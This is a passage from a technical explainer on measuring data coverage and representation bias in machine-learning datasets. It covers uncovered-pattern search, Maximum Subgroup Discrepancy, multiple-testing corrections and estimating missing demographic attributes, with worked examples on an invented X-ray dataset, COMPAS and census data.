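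Real datasets were much easier. With a million Airbnb listings and up to 17 yes/no attributes, which give about 129 million patterns, all three algorithms finished in under two minutes. Simply counting everything did not finish within the time limit in any test. Increasing the number of listings from 10,000 to a million barely changed the running time, because most of the work depends on the number of patterns.

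The researchers also used a catalogue of 116,300 diamonds with seven attributes, each with three to ten possible values. Bottom-up search was the slowest here, because it had to start from more than 100,000 full combinations. DeepDiver was about as fast as the best alternative, or faster, whatever the minimum. When the researchers limited it to single values and pairs, it searched 35 Airbnb attributes in about 10 seconds.

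Any of these methods would be quick enough for a dataset like the invented one. The choice matters more when a developer adds many acquisition attributes, such as scanner model, image view and exposure settings.

These attributes may be in separate databases, with ethnicity in the patient register and scanner model in the image archive. The search then has to link the tables before counting. Lin, Guan and colleagues address this problem in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage in Databases with Multiple Relations*. Shahbazi and colleagues explain that this method can save time by using a sample of the data, since the search only has to determine whether a count reaches the minimum. If nobody recorded the attributes, as is common with images, someone has to label at least some of the records first.

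### What a search found in criminal records

Asudeh and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had published it as part of an investigation into racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. The researchers checked combinations of sex, four age bands, four racial groups and seven categories of marital status, and required only 10 records for each combination to count as covered.

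Each attribute value had enough records on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns: 19 combined two attributes, 23 combined three and 23 combined all four. One of the pairs was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had only two, and both had reoffended several times. A model might rely on these two records and predict that every widowed Hispanic person would reoffend, or it might ignore them and have to base its predictions on other people's behaviour. The counts identify a group for which the data provide almost no evidence, but they cannot show which of these would happen or whether the prediction would be wrong.

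### Choosing which records to add

One new record can help fill several gaps. Suppose the invented dataset has 12 records from group C at hospital 2 and 14 from people in group C aged 80 or over. To reach 30 in each, the developer could collect 18 records for one gap and 16 for the other, 34 in all. But X-rays from hospital 2 of people in group C aged 80 or over count towards both, so 18 of these would be enough.

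Asudeh and colleagues treat the general task as a hitting set problem, which involves finding the smallest collection of items that includes at least one from each of several sets. Here, the items are full combinations of values, and each uncovered pattern is the set of full combinations that match it. Finding the smallest collection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

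A greedy algorithm picks the full combination that matches the most uncovered patterns, removes those patterns from the list, and repeats until none are left. The resulting collection may not be the smallest possible, but there is a proven limit on how much larger it can be, which grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

Checking every full combination at each step would be slow, so the algorithm builds each combination one attribute at a time. After choosing each value, it keeps a list of the patterns that the combination could still match. If the list contains fewer patterns than the best combination so far matches, the algorithm abandons the partial combination. In tests on a million Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, the greedy algorithm finished within seconds in every setting, while a direct version finished in only one setting.

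The greedy algorithm chooses which combinations to collect, but not how many records of each. It stops once at least one chosen combination matches each pattern, even though a pattern with 12 records, for example, needs 18 more to reach a minimum of 30. The paper does not explain how the developer should set those numbers.

The smallest set of additions can also come entirely from one subgroup. If the developer adds 18 people aged 80 or over from group C at hospital 2, that pair reaches 30, but at least 18 of the 30 are now in the oldest age band. Younger members of group C at hospital 2 are as scarce as before. Covering every age band within the pair would take at least 150 records. A developer who wants to cover all combinations of three attributes therefore has to give the algorithm every uncovered combination of three, including the more specific versions of uncovered pairs, rather than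 only the maximal patterns.

Some gaps cannot or should not be filled. Asudeh and colleagues have a domain expert write validation rules that list impossible combinations, such as pregnant men. The algorithm checks the rules as it builds each combination, so it never recommends collecting an impossible one. The expert also reviews the maximal uncovered patterns and marks those that do not matter.

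In the COMPAS test, the rules excluded people of unknown marital status and people under 20 who were not single. The algorithm then recommended five kinds of record to cover the remaining pairs, including Hispanic widows and widowers aged 20 to 40. The age rule is questionable because it excludes real people, such as married 19-year-olds. They are rare, but a model might well have to make predictions about them.

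Acquisition attributes can also produce impossible combinations. If hospital 3 opened at the start of the third period, it has no X-rays from the first two, so 60 of the 360 full combinations can never be filled. The shortage of group C patients at hospital 2, however, should stay on the list if such patients might go there in future.

### Coverage for age and other continuous attributes

All these methods need categories, and the previous section showed how much the choice of age bands can change the results. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues avoid bands in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (2021) by checking whether each possible value has enough similar records around it. A point is covered if at least *k* records lie within a distance ρ of it.

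For example, let *k* be 30 and ρ be two years of age. An 82-year-old is covered if the dataset has at least 30 people aged 80 to 84. The invented dataset has 300 people aged 80 or over, so the 80-and-over group passes a minimum of 30. But if 290 of them are under 90, at most 10 are within two years of a 95-year-old, so a 95-year-old is uncovered.

With two attributes, such as age and date, each record is a point on a plane. The exact algorithm divides the plane into regions, called Voronoi cells, within which the same *k* records are nearest. To check a point, it finds the point's cell and tests whether all *k* records are within distance ρ of it. The number of cells grows rapidly with more attributes, so for three or more the researchers use an approximation. They pick random points, check whether each is covered, and train a classifier to predict the answer for other points. They keep doubling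 the number of points until the classifier's error is small enough, 1% by default. A decision tree then describes the uncovered regions as ranges that a person can read.

Combining age and date requires deciding how many years of age are equivalent to one year of calendar time. The researchers rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1. If the ages in the invented dataset run from 18 to 98 and the dates span eight years, a ten-year difference in age counts the same as a one-year difference in date, although adding a single 108-year-old would change this ratio.

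The radius is also hard to choose. One of their suggestions is to make the neighbourhood large enough to contain *ck* records if the data were spread evenly, where *c* is a small number such as 2. For age and date in the invented dataset, with *k* = 30 and *c* = 2, this gives πρ² = 60/10,000, so ρ is about 0.044, equivalent to 3.5 years of age or four months of calendar time. With 100,000 records, the radius would shrink to about 1.1 years of age, so the test would be stricter for the larger dataset. Another suggestion is to choose the radius that leaves a fixed share of the space, such as 10%, uncovered. This helps to find the weakest areas, but it produces a gap of that size in any dataset. Neither method determines how similar two patients must be for a model to learn about one from the other.

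### How many records are enough?

The usual advice to have 20 to 50 records in each small subgroup comes from a 1976 textbook on survey sampling. This is a low standard even for surveys, because a proportion near 50% estimated from 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Asudeh and colleagues found some support for the rule in COMPAS. They trained a decision tree to predict reoffending from sex, age, race and marital status. Of the dataset's 100 Hispanic women, they kept 20 for testing and added between zero and 80 to the training data. With none in training, accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50%, compared with 76% for everyone. Accuracy for Hispanic women rose as more were added, with smaller gains after about 40. The researchers considered this consistent with a minimum of about 30.

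This is weak evidence for a general rule. The test included only 20 people, so the measured accuracy of 50% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The model also used only four simple attributes, so the result may not apply to image models.

The same shortage can also affect groups differently. When the researchers removed everyone in the "other races" category from the training data, accuracy was 39% for the women in that category and 59% for the men, apparently because the men behaved more like the people who remained.

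Asudeh and colleagues trained models to predict whether each point in a picture was part of a cat or the background, using about 11,000 labelled points. They removed the training points around one ear. The best model, a decision tree, then missed 54% of the cat's points in that area, compared with less than 5% overall, because it drew the outline straight across the gap. After they restored the points, it missed less than 2%. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a second test, which left an equally empty area in a place that did not help to define the cat's outline. Performance there differed from the overall result by only about 4%, because the model could infer the labels from the surrounding points.

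A fixed minimum also ignores the label. If 10% of patients have a disease, a subgroup with 30 records will have about three ill people, and could have none. The developer can include the label as another attribute in the search, though this doubles the number of full combinations to 720 and triples the number of patterns to 4,320. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) similarly counts how often each label occurs with each visual concept in collections of faces, birds and skin lesions. The counts were very uneven in all three. Pairs with fewer training images also tended to have weaker internal representations in the model, although this does not show that adding images would have strengthened them.

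A better minimum comes from measuring how a model improves with more data. The developer trains the model with different numbers of records from a subgroup and plots the error as a learning curve. Error usually falls quickly and then levels off, and the developer can set the minimum near where it levels off. Shahbazi and colleagues describe Slice Tuner, a method that uses these curves to decide how many records to buy for each subgroup. It updates the curves as new records arrive, because data for one subgroup can also improve the model for others. However, the smallest subgroups, for which the developer most needs a curve, may have too few records to produce a reliable one.

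*Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) also recommends setting the minimum by studying how well a model fits the data, and gives a medical example with a minimum of 200. A subgroup with 150 records falls short of that, though it has three times the minimum under the survey rule. If a developer cannot justify one number, running the search with several minimums will show which gaps depend on the choice. In the invented dataset, group C at hospital 2 is covered if the minimum is 10 but uncovered if it is 30. At 50, groups B and C at hospital 3 are uncovered as well.

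## How is a dataset compared with its target population across all subgroups?

The search for uncovered patterns only counts records within the dataset. It can show that the invented dataset has 12 X-rays of group C patients from hospital 2, but not whether a sample that matched the target population would have 12 or 200. To find that out for every subgroup, the developer has to compare the dataset's distribution with the population's over many attributes at once. In such a comparison, chance alone can make a good dataset look very different from its population.

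### Why chance differences add up

Even if the developer drew 10,000 records at random from the target population, the sample's shares would differ slightly from the population's. Total variation distance adds up these differences over all the full combinations of values. It would average about 0.005 for ethnic group alone and about 0.08 for 360 equally common combinations. With 14 yes/no attributes, there are 16,384 combinations. If these were equally common, more than half would have no records, and the distance would average 0.54 even with random sampling.

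The developer would need about 23,000 records to bring the average down to 0.05 for 360 combinations, and about a million for 16,384. Each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of combinations, and so roughly doubles the number of records needed. For total variation, the number of records needed for a given accuracy, called the sample complexity, therefore grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

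Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, score a survey as one minus the total variation distance between its sample and the world's population. They divided the population into 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, and scored seven international surveys of about 1,000 people each. In simulations, even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 people scored only 0.79. The real surveys averaged 0.34 on these combinations, although they scored 0.99 for gender alone and 0.83 for continent alone.

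Wasserstein distances, which extend the earth mover's distance to several attributes, have a similar problem. With many dimensions, even a large sample leaves most points far from the nearest record. For *d* continuous attributes and *n* records, the error can shrink as slowly as *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, so halving it for 14 attributes can take 16,384 times as many records. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) lists one version, Wasserstein-1, as needing infinitely many samples, but the theorem it cites is about what computers can calculate, not how many samples are needed. If each attribute has a limited number of values, the estimate converges as records accumulate.

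### The largest gap in any subgroup

Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), the measure that Němeček and colleagues propose, avoids adding up the differences. It is the largest difference between a subgroup's shares in two distributions:

MSD(μ, ν) = max abs(μ(*S*) − ν(*S*)) over all subgroups *S*

If μ is the dataset and ν the target population, μ(*S*) is the subgroup's allocation and ν(*S*) its prevalence. A subgroup can specify any number of attributes, like the patterns in the previous section. An MSD of 0.15 means that no subgroup's allocation differs from its prevalence by more than 15 percentage points. In the invented dataset, the MSD for ethnic group is 0.15 because group A has 80% of the records and 65% of the population. The subgroup with the largest gap can therefore be over-represented.

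The MSD is at least as large as the largest difference for any single full combination, because full combinations are subgroups too. It is at most the total variation, which is the largest difference for any collection of full combinations, whether or not they form a subgroup.

Suppose a dataset is 70% men instead of 50% but otherwise matches its population. With 360 equally common combinations of attributes, each combination's share differs by only about 0.001, while the MSD and total variation distance are both 0.20. The MSD is less sensitive when overrepresented and underrepresented combinations alternate, so that the gaps partly or fully cancel in broader subgroups. For example, the earlier dataset of 500 black men and 500 white women has a total variation distance of 0.5 but an MSD of 0.25 if the population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. With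 ten yes/no attributes, a dataset could lack half of the 1,024 full combinations and still match the population on every combination of nine or fewer attributes. The total variation distance would then be 0.5 and the MSD less than 0.001.

### How many records the MSD needs

Each subgroup's share is a simple proportion, which a sample estimates well. The main risk is that at least one of the many shares is badly wrong by chance. With |*P*| yes/no attributes there are 3<sup>|*P*|</sup> possible subgroups, because each attribute can be yes, no or open. The chance of a large error in any one share falls exponentially as records accumulate, so the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. That makes it proportional to the number of attributes. Němeček and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

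true MSD ≤ estimated MSD + 4√((2|*P*| + ln(2/δ)) / 2*N*)

where *N* is the size of the smaller of the two samples. With 14 yes/no attributes, 100,000 records from each source and δ = 0.05, the error term is about 0.05. An estimate of 0.10 would therefore mean, with at least 90% probability, that the true MSD is no more than 0.15. The error term is 0.16 with 10,000 records and 0.50 with 1,000, so the bound is of little use for small datasets.

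The bound is looser than it needs to be. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, directly to the 3<sup>14</sup> subgroups gives an error of about 0.02 for 100,000 records. But the formula also applies only to yes/no attributes, so an attribute with ten values has to become ten yes/no columns. The 14 attributes in the researchers' comparisons of US states have 65 values in total, which would raise the formula's error term to about 0.10.

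### Searching for the subgroup

Measuring every subgroup would take too long when there are billions, so Němeček and colleagues treat the search as a classification problem. They label each record by its source and look for a single rule, such as "women over 60", that best separates the dataset from the population. In the invented dataset, the rule "group A" misses 20% of the dataset's records and wrongly includes 65% of the population. These error rates add up to 0.85, which is one minus the gap of 0.15. The rule with the lowest total error therefore describes the subgroup with the largest surplus in the dataset. Swapping the labels and searching again finds the subgroup with the largest shortage.

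The researchers use mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes/no variable for each attribute value determines whether the rule includes it, and constraints determine which records satisfy the rule. The solver divides the possible rules into branches and discards a branch once it has proved that no rule in it gives a larger gap than the largest found so far. If the solver finishes, it has found the largest gap in the samples. The researchers consider only subgroups with at least ten records across the two samples.

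*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) provides this method as free software. It takes two tables with the same columns and returns the subgroup as a readable rule. It can also test whether the bias in one chosen subgroup exceeds a given tolerance.

### Tests on US census data

Němeček and colleagues tested the MSD on ten comparisons, using 2018 data from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Five compared groups of Californians, such as people earning more than $50,000 a year and people earning less. The other five compared pairs of states, such as Hawaii and Maine. The number of protected attributes ranged from three or four (the paper gives both figures) to 14. The Hawaii and Maine data had 13,837 records and more than 5 billion possible subgroups.

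The researchers calculated each distance on samples of increasing size, starting at 1,000 records, with five repeats and a limit of ten minutes per calculation. Total variation often changed by about 0.3 between the smallest and largest samples. The Wasserstein distances also settled slowly, while the MSD settled much sooner. The researchers compared each estimate with the same measure's value on the largest available sample, so the test is evidence of stability rather than accuracy. In all but 13 runs, the solver proved it had found the largest gap. Those 13 runs came from three comparisons with many attributes and records. Two general rule-learning programs never found a larger gap.

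Another measure, maximum mean discrepancy, was about as stable as the MSD. It compares the average similarity of records from the same source with that of records from different sources. The researchers defined similarity as the fraction of attributes on which two records match, so the measure depends only on how each attribute is distributed on its own. This explains why a small sample is enough. The discrepancy would be zero for the dataset of black men and white women, even though half the population's combinations are missing. Other definitions of similarity can detect missing combinations but may need more data.

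The maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD) was about 0.7 between Hawaii and Maine and 0.3 between Mississippi and New Hampshire, while maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distances were between 0.15 and 0.2 for both pairs. White people make up well over 90% of Maine's population and about a quarter of Hawaii's, so race alone would produce a gap of about 0.7. Adding conditions to the rule that defines a subgroup makes the subgroup smaller, which limits how large its gap can be.

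### How a large gap hides a small group

Suppose a subgroup makes up 4% of the target population and is almost absent from the dataset. Its gap is just under 0.04, so in the invented dataset the MSD would not reveal it, because group A's surplus of 0.15 is larger. Even with a seemingly good MSD of 0.04, any subgroup that makes up 4% or less of the population could be missing completely. An error term of 0.05 would be larger than the 4% subgroup's entire share.

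The MSD favors large groups by definition. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues prove in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) that the MSD, when used to compare a classifier's positive and negative decisions, picks the same subgroup as a fairness measure by Kearns and colleagues. That measure multiplies a subgroup's disparity by its share of the population, which prevents tiny subgroups with unreliable data from dominating the result. Ratio-based measures would treat small groups more equally, but they can't be written as the linear constraints that the researchers' solver needs.

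The developer can partly solve the problem by repeating the search within smaller groups. For example, if the developer compares only the group C records with the group C population, every share is relative to group C. A shortage of women over 80 in the group could then produce a large gap, though the estimate would depend on 500 records instead of 10,000.

### Ratios and similarity scores

Differences and ratios can highlight different groups in the same data. Rivelli, Lefaiver and colleagues (2024), in *A novel approach to assessing disparity in representativeness of clinical trial participants*, compared 4,537 trial participants at a US healthcare system with all 195,726 patients of the doctors running the trials. Non-Hispanic White people's share of the participants was 4.32 percentage points above their share of the patients, the largest difference of any racial or ethnic group, but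 the ratio of the two shares was only 1.06. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders had the smallest difference, a shortfall of 0.12 points, but the lowest ratio, 0.43.

That ratio is based on four people, whereas a sample that matched the population would have had nine or ten. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* describes Cosmos, a database of 298 million US patients in which American Indians and Alaska Natives have almost the same ratio, 0.42 (1.04% of patients compared with 2.48% in the census). That 1.04% is about three million people, so chance cannot explain the shortfall. Differences in how race is recorded might explain it, since Cosmos lists 12.64% of patients under "other" races, compared with 2.18% in the census.

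A search for the lowest ratio would have the opposite weakness to the MSD. Any combination with no records has a ratio of zero, so the results would mostly be very rare combinations. The developer can avoid this by ranking only subgroups above a chosen prevalence, such as 1%.

Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting total variation together with the design effect, which is more sensitive to severe shortages. The design effect measures how much precision an analyst loses by reweighting the data to match the population. It equals Σ *q*²/*p*, where *p* is allocation and *q* is prevalence. In the invented dataset, the design effect for ethnic group is 1.25, so 10,000 records estimate a population average about as precisely as 8,000 from a matching sample. If 450 of group C's 500 records were from group A instead, total variation would rise only from 0.15 to 0.195, but the design effect would rise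 to 5.3, equivalent to about 1,900 records from a matching sample.

DSAP's similarity score, one minus total variation, can also cover several attributes at once. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared their facial-expression datasets on age, gender and race separately, and then on all 126 combinations. Two of the datasets, JAFFE and ADFES, had a similarity of 0.91 for age, 0.36 for gender and 0 for race. Their combined similarity was also 0, because no combination occurs in both. Seven datasets from internet searches had combined similarities above 0.74 to one another, so pooling them would add images but few new kinds of people.

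The datasets' average score for age rose by 0.06 when the researchers used the world's age distribution as the target instead of equal shares, because the ages the datasets lacked were also less common in the world. The combined score has the same sampling problem as total variation. JAFFE contains only ten people, so its similarity to a target of equal shares for 126 groups could not exceed 10/126, or about 0.08, whichever groups those people belonged to.

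Some calculations leave out groups that are missing from the dataset. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, compared a COVID-19 imaging archive with the US census using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a relative of Kullback-Leibler divergence that is always finite. Their sum included only categories with people in both sources. If the invented dataset were 80% A and 20% B, with nobody from group C, this rule would reduce the underlying divergence from 0.08 to 0.006. Whitney and colleagues also suggest using ratios to examine individual subgroups.

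### Confidence intervals and false alarms

A confidence interval indicates how far chance could have moved an estimate, but the usual formula is unreliable for small counts. Rivelli and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.00% to 0.18% for the Pacific Islander share of trial participants, which is below the group's 0.21% share of patients. An exact interval for four of the 4,442 participants with recorded ethnicity runs from about 0.02% to 0.23%. The true ratio of trial share to patient share could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1, so the data do not rule out equal representation. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that Bayesian models may give more accurate estimates, but argues that they do not support the same kind of statistical analysis as confidence intervals.

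Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. The invented dataset has 1,439 patterns, not counting the one that matches everybody. If the dataset were a random sample of the population and the developer tested each pattern at the usual 5% level, about 72 patterns would appear to differ from the population by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. This makes shortages in small groups very hard to detect. If a matching dataset would have about 30 records from a subgroup, a single test for a shortage would flag a count of 20 or fewer. After correction for 1,439 tests, it would flag only a count of 10 or fewer. If the expected number were 10, the test would not flag the subgroup even if it were absent from the dataset.

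The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were involved. For a 5% limit, the developer sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 0.05*k*/*m*, where *k* is its position in the list, and flags every subgroup up to that point. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, which may not hold for overlapping subgroups. Cherian and Candès limited the false discovery rate to 10% when they examined a model's errors across 58 subgroups in the COMPAS data (*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, 2023).

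Cherian and Candès also use the bootstrap to set a margin of error for all subgroups together. They repeatedly draw new samples from the data, with replacement, and record the largest deviation across subgroups in each. This accounts for overlap between subgroups, but the smallest ones vary so much that they would make the margin too wide to be useful for the rest. So the researchers scale the deviations by group size, treating any group below a minimum size as if it were that size. Their method is for auditing models. To compare a dataset with known population shares, the developer can simulate random samples from that population and check whether the largest gap in the real dataset exceeds the largest gap in 95% of the simulated samples.

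When data are scarce, an audit that flags no subgroups is only weak evidence that there are no disparities. For one model audited in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the researchers tested about 31 subgroups and found an average of only 0.3 significant violations after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In very large datasets, by contrast, even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tests whether a disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance. To check representation, the developer could test whether a subgroup's ratio is below 0.8, the threshold that Rivelli and colleagues used.

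The MSD search needs similar care, because the largest of many estimated gaps tends to be an overestimate. The developer can search for the subgroup with the largest gap in half of the records, then measure that subgroup's gap in the other half. The second measurement involves only one subgroup, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

### When only separate totals are known

Official statistics may not give the population share for every combination of attributes. The developer might know only that 15% of the target population belongs to ethnic group C and 12% is aged 80 or over. The share in both groups could then be anywhere from 0 to 12%. If ethnicity and age were unrelated, it would be 1.8%, or 180 people in a sample of 10,000. A dataset of that size with 14 such people might have a severe shortage, or none if group C is much younger than the rest of the population.

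Separate totals for each attribute still set a lower limit on the MSD, because each attribute value is itself a subgroup. Group A's surplus means the invented dataset's MSD is at least 0.15, whatever the joint distribution. If official tables cover some pairs of attributes, the developer can check those pairs exactly and give a range of possible gaps for the others.

Assuming that attributes are unrelated can give very wrong results. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) examined a million fictional people whom Nvidia generated to represent South Korean adults. Their sex and age distributions matched official figures almost exactly, but Nvidia had assumed that sex, education and field of study influence occupation independently. The proportions of engineering and humanities graduates working in plant and machine operation differ by 14.84 percentage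 points in official data, but by only 1.00 among the fictional people. Women's share of male-dominated occupations was also two to three times the official figure, although the size of that discrepancy depends partly on how one classifies job titles. If a developer used these people as the target population, a dataset that matched South Korea perfectly would appear to have large gaps.

A better option is to combine current totals for each attribute with an older or smaller survey that recorded the attributes together. Iterative proportional fitting, also called raking, rescales the survey's table to match the totals for one attribute, then the next, and repeats until all the totals match. This preserves the survey's associations between attributes, including any that are out of date. A combination absent from the survey stays at zero.

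There is usually no census of acquisition attributes. The closest substitute may be records from the hospitals that will use the model. Rivelli and colleagues did something similar when they compared trial participants with the patients of the doctors running the trials. The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. People aged 80 or over made up 8.0% of trial participants, 10.1% of those doctors' patients and about 4% of the region's population, so they were under-represented compared with the patients but over-represented compared with the region.

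## What can be done when attributes were not recorded or are legally protected?

Every count so far requires a record of each patient's sex, age, ethnic group, hospital and date. Many datasets lack this information, either because nobody recorded it or because the curators removed it before publication. The developer then has to obtain or estimate the missing attributes, and privacy law may limit both.

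### What published datasets record

*State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 public collections of abdominal CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). It assessed the 19 collections with at least 100 cases for eight kinds of bias. About half were at high risk of under-representing some racial or ethnic groups.

There was often too little information to give a rating. Of the 17 collections in the review's table of ratings, 11 have no rating for temporal bias, which concerns changes in equipment and medical practice over time, and two have none for demographic bias. A single reviewer made the ratings, and the scoring system counts two missing ratings as one high-risk rating. The ratings are judgements of risk, so they do not show how many patients lack a recorded sex, age or ethnicity.

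The review's inventory lists 42 collections of scans. It gives no number of contributing centres for seven of them (17%) and no country for six (14%). Of the 35 collections with a known number of centres, 23 come from a single centre.

Danaei and colleagues report that about 75% of the datasets come from North America and Europe, and 21% from the United States. However, the inventory shows that 20 of the 42 collections, or 48%, include American scans. The 21% seems to come from counting each country once for every collection it contributed to, which gives 94 entries, 20 of them American. This method counts a country the same whether it contributed a few scans or thousands. If the 75% was calculated the same way, neither figure is a share of patients.

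The collections also overlap, so their 50,256 scans include only 20,559 distinct ones. For example, the liver collection LiTS has 201 scans. A second collection reuses all of them, and about 131 of the 140 scans in a third also come from LiTS. A developer who pooled all three would have 542 records but only about 210 distinct scans. Any group that was common in LiTS would appear to have more than twice as many records as it really had. Copies of the same scan could also end up in both the training and test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

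Even a low rate of missing data can affect whether a small group appears underrepresented. In the clinical trials that Rivelli and colleagues examined, ethnicity was missing for 95 of the 4,537 participants, or 2%. The shortfall of Pacific Islanders was only five or six people, so it would disappear if six of those 95 were Pacific Islanders.

Image collections from the web have similar problems. The survey by Mehrabi and colleagues reproduces an analysis in which the United States and Great Britain were the top sources for both ImageNet and the later Open Images. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues note that the text collections used to train language models over-represent urban, educated and well-connected people. The extent is hard to measure because most web pages do not include the author's age or ethnicity.

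Sometimes the information does not exist anywhere. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues report that in many regions, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, data on poverty and health are too coarse to describe local conditions. A developer there may have neither data on the attributes of the people in a dataset nor reliable figures for the target population.

### Ways to fill the gaps

*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes several ways to obtain demographic data. The most direct is to ask people. Their answers are usually the best source for attributes such as ethnicity, which depend partly on how people see themselves. But patients in an old archive may have moved or died, and some groups may be less willing to answer. If 50% of the patients in groups A and B of the invented dataset replied,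 but only 30% of those in group C, then group C would make up 3.1% of the replies, although it has 5% of the records.

Another option is to link the dataset to one that already has the attributes, such as a hospital's patient register. This avoids contacting anyone, but it needs names or patient numbers, which curators usually remove before publishing a dataset. Matching by name can also fail more often for some groups, such as people who changed their name when they married.

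People can also label records by looking at them. Bogen advises keeping perceived characteristics separate from actual ones, since an annotator can only judge from a photograph how someone appears. Appearance is what matters for some purposes. When a developer tests whether a face-detection program works on dark skin, the skin tone in the picture is more relevant than the person's ethnicity. An annotator looking at an X-ray can easily tell a frontal view from a lateral one but cannot see which ethnic group the patient identifies with.

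The cheapest method for a large dataset is to have a classifier predict the attribute from a name, address or image, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did for the 20 facial-expression datasets. Models can predict race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but Tinco Aliaga and colleagues attribute this to race being correlated with exposure, contrast and positioning, so such a classifier might fail at a hospital that takes its images differently.

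A developer can also use a proxy without predicting anything about individuals. For example, the developer could compare the number of X-rays from postcodes where most people belong to group C with the number from other postcodes. This could show that the dataset has few patients from the first set of postcodes, but not that it has few from group C, because the patients from an area may not be typical of the people who live there.

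Bogen also describes "cohort discovery", which looks for clusters of people with poor outcomes without identifying their demographic characteristics. It could help the developer find X-rays on which a model performs poorly, but it would not show whether group C is under-represented.

### How classifier errors distort a small group's share

Suppose nobody recorded ethnic group in the invented dataset, so the developer uses a classifier to identify the patients in group C. The classifier identifies 90% of the people in group C (its sensitivity) and excludes 95% of everyone else (its specificity). It finds 450 of the 500 people in group C but also includes 475 of the other 9,500. Group C therefore appears to have 925 records, or 9.25% of the dataset instead of its true 5%.

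If *p* is the group's true share, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, then

apparent share = *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

For a small group, the second term can be larger than the first, because even a low error rate produces many mistakes when it applies to almost everyone. If the dataset had nobody from group C, the classifier would still assign 5% of the patients to that group.

These errors can hide a gap completely. Group C has only 12 records at hospital 2. The classifier would find about 11 of them and wrongly add about 124 of the hospital's other 2,488 patients to the group. The group would then appear to have about 135 records, well above a minimum of 30.

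In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) used DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, to find the women in three sets of photographs from two collections, FERET and UTKFace. They report DeepFace's accuracy (the share of all labels that were correct) and precision (the share of the people it labelled female who were women). The counts in the last two columns follow from those figures.

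| Photographs | Women | Accuracy | Precision | Labelled female | Of these, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 994 from FERET | 403 | 79.57% | 99.5% | 202 | 201 |
| 3,000 from UTKFace | 200 | 93.56% | 52.02% | 173 | 90 |
| 3,000 from UTKFace | 20 | 96.53% | 8.0% | 100 | 8 |

In the last set, the program made women look five times as common as they were. If the developer required at least 50 women, they would conclude that the set had enough, though it had only 20. The program's accuracy of 96.53%, though high, was below the 99.33% it would have scored by labelling everyone male.

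In the FERET photographs, the same program missed half of the women, so their share appeared to be 20% instead of 41%. In the UTKFace set with 200 women, it missed 110 women and labelled 83 men as female. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the total was roughly right even though almost half of the people labelled female were men. A plausible total therefore does not show that the individual labels are correct.

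If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, the formula can be reversed to estimate the true share, where *a* is the apparent share:

*p* = (*a* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

In the invented dataset, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5%. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the developer assumed 95% and the true specificity were 94%, the estimate for group C would be 6.1%, or about 610 people instead of 500.

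The error rates should come from the same dataset, since DeepFace's error rates varied so much between collections. The developer could ask a random sample of 500 patients for their ethnic group and compare the answers with the classifier's labels. But the sample would include only about 25 people from group C, too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. The correction also adjusts only the total and does not identify which 450 of the 925 people belong to group C. A count for women from group C at hospital 2 would need error rates for that combination.

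### Testing coverage with questions about groups of images

Human annotators may be more accurate than a classifier, but having them label every image is expensive. Mousavi and colleagues reduce the work by showing an annotator up to 50 photographs at once and asking, for example, whether at least one shows a woman. They don't need to label every image because they only want to find out whether the dataset has some minimum number of women.

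If the answer is no, all the photographs in the group can be set aside. If the answer is yes, the group has at least one woman, and the algorithm splits it in half and repeats the question for each half. If both answers are yes, the group has at least two women. If the answer for the first half is no, the second half must contain a woman, so the algorithm skips the question for that half. It keeps a count of the fewest women consistent with the answers so far and stops when that count reaches the required minimum.

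Suppose a set has 16 images and the minimum is three women. The annotator answers yes for the whole set and then for both halves, which shows that there are at least two women. The next two questions cover one quarter from each half. Both answers are no, so the other two quarters must each contain a woman. The algorithm splits one of these quarters in two, and the annotator answers yes for both parts. That quarter has at least two women and the other has at least one, so seven questions are enough to show that the set meets the minimum.

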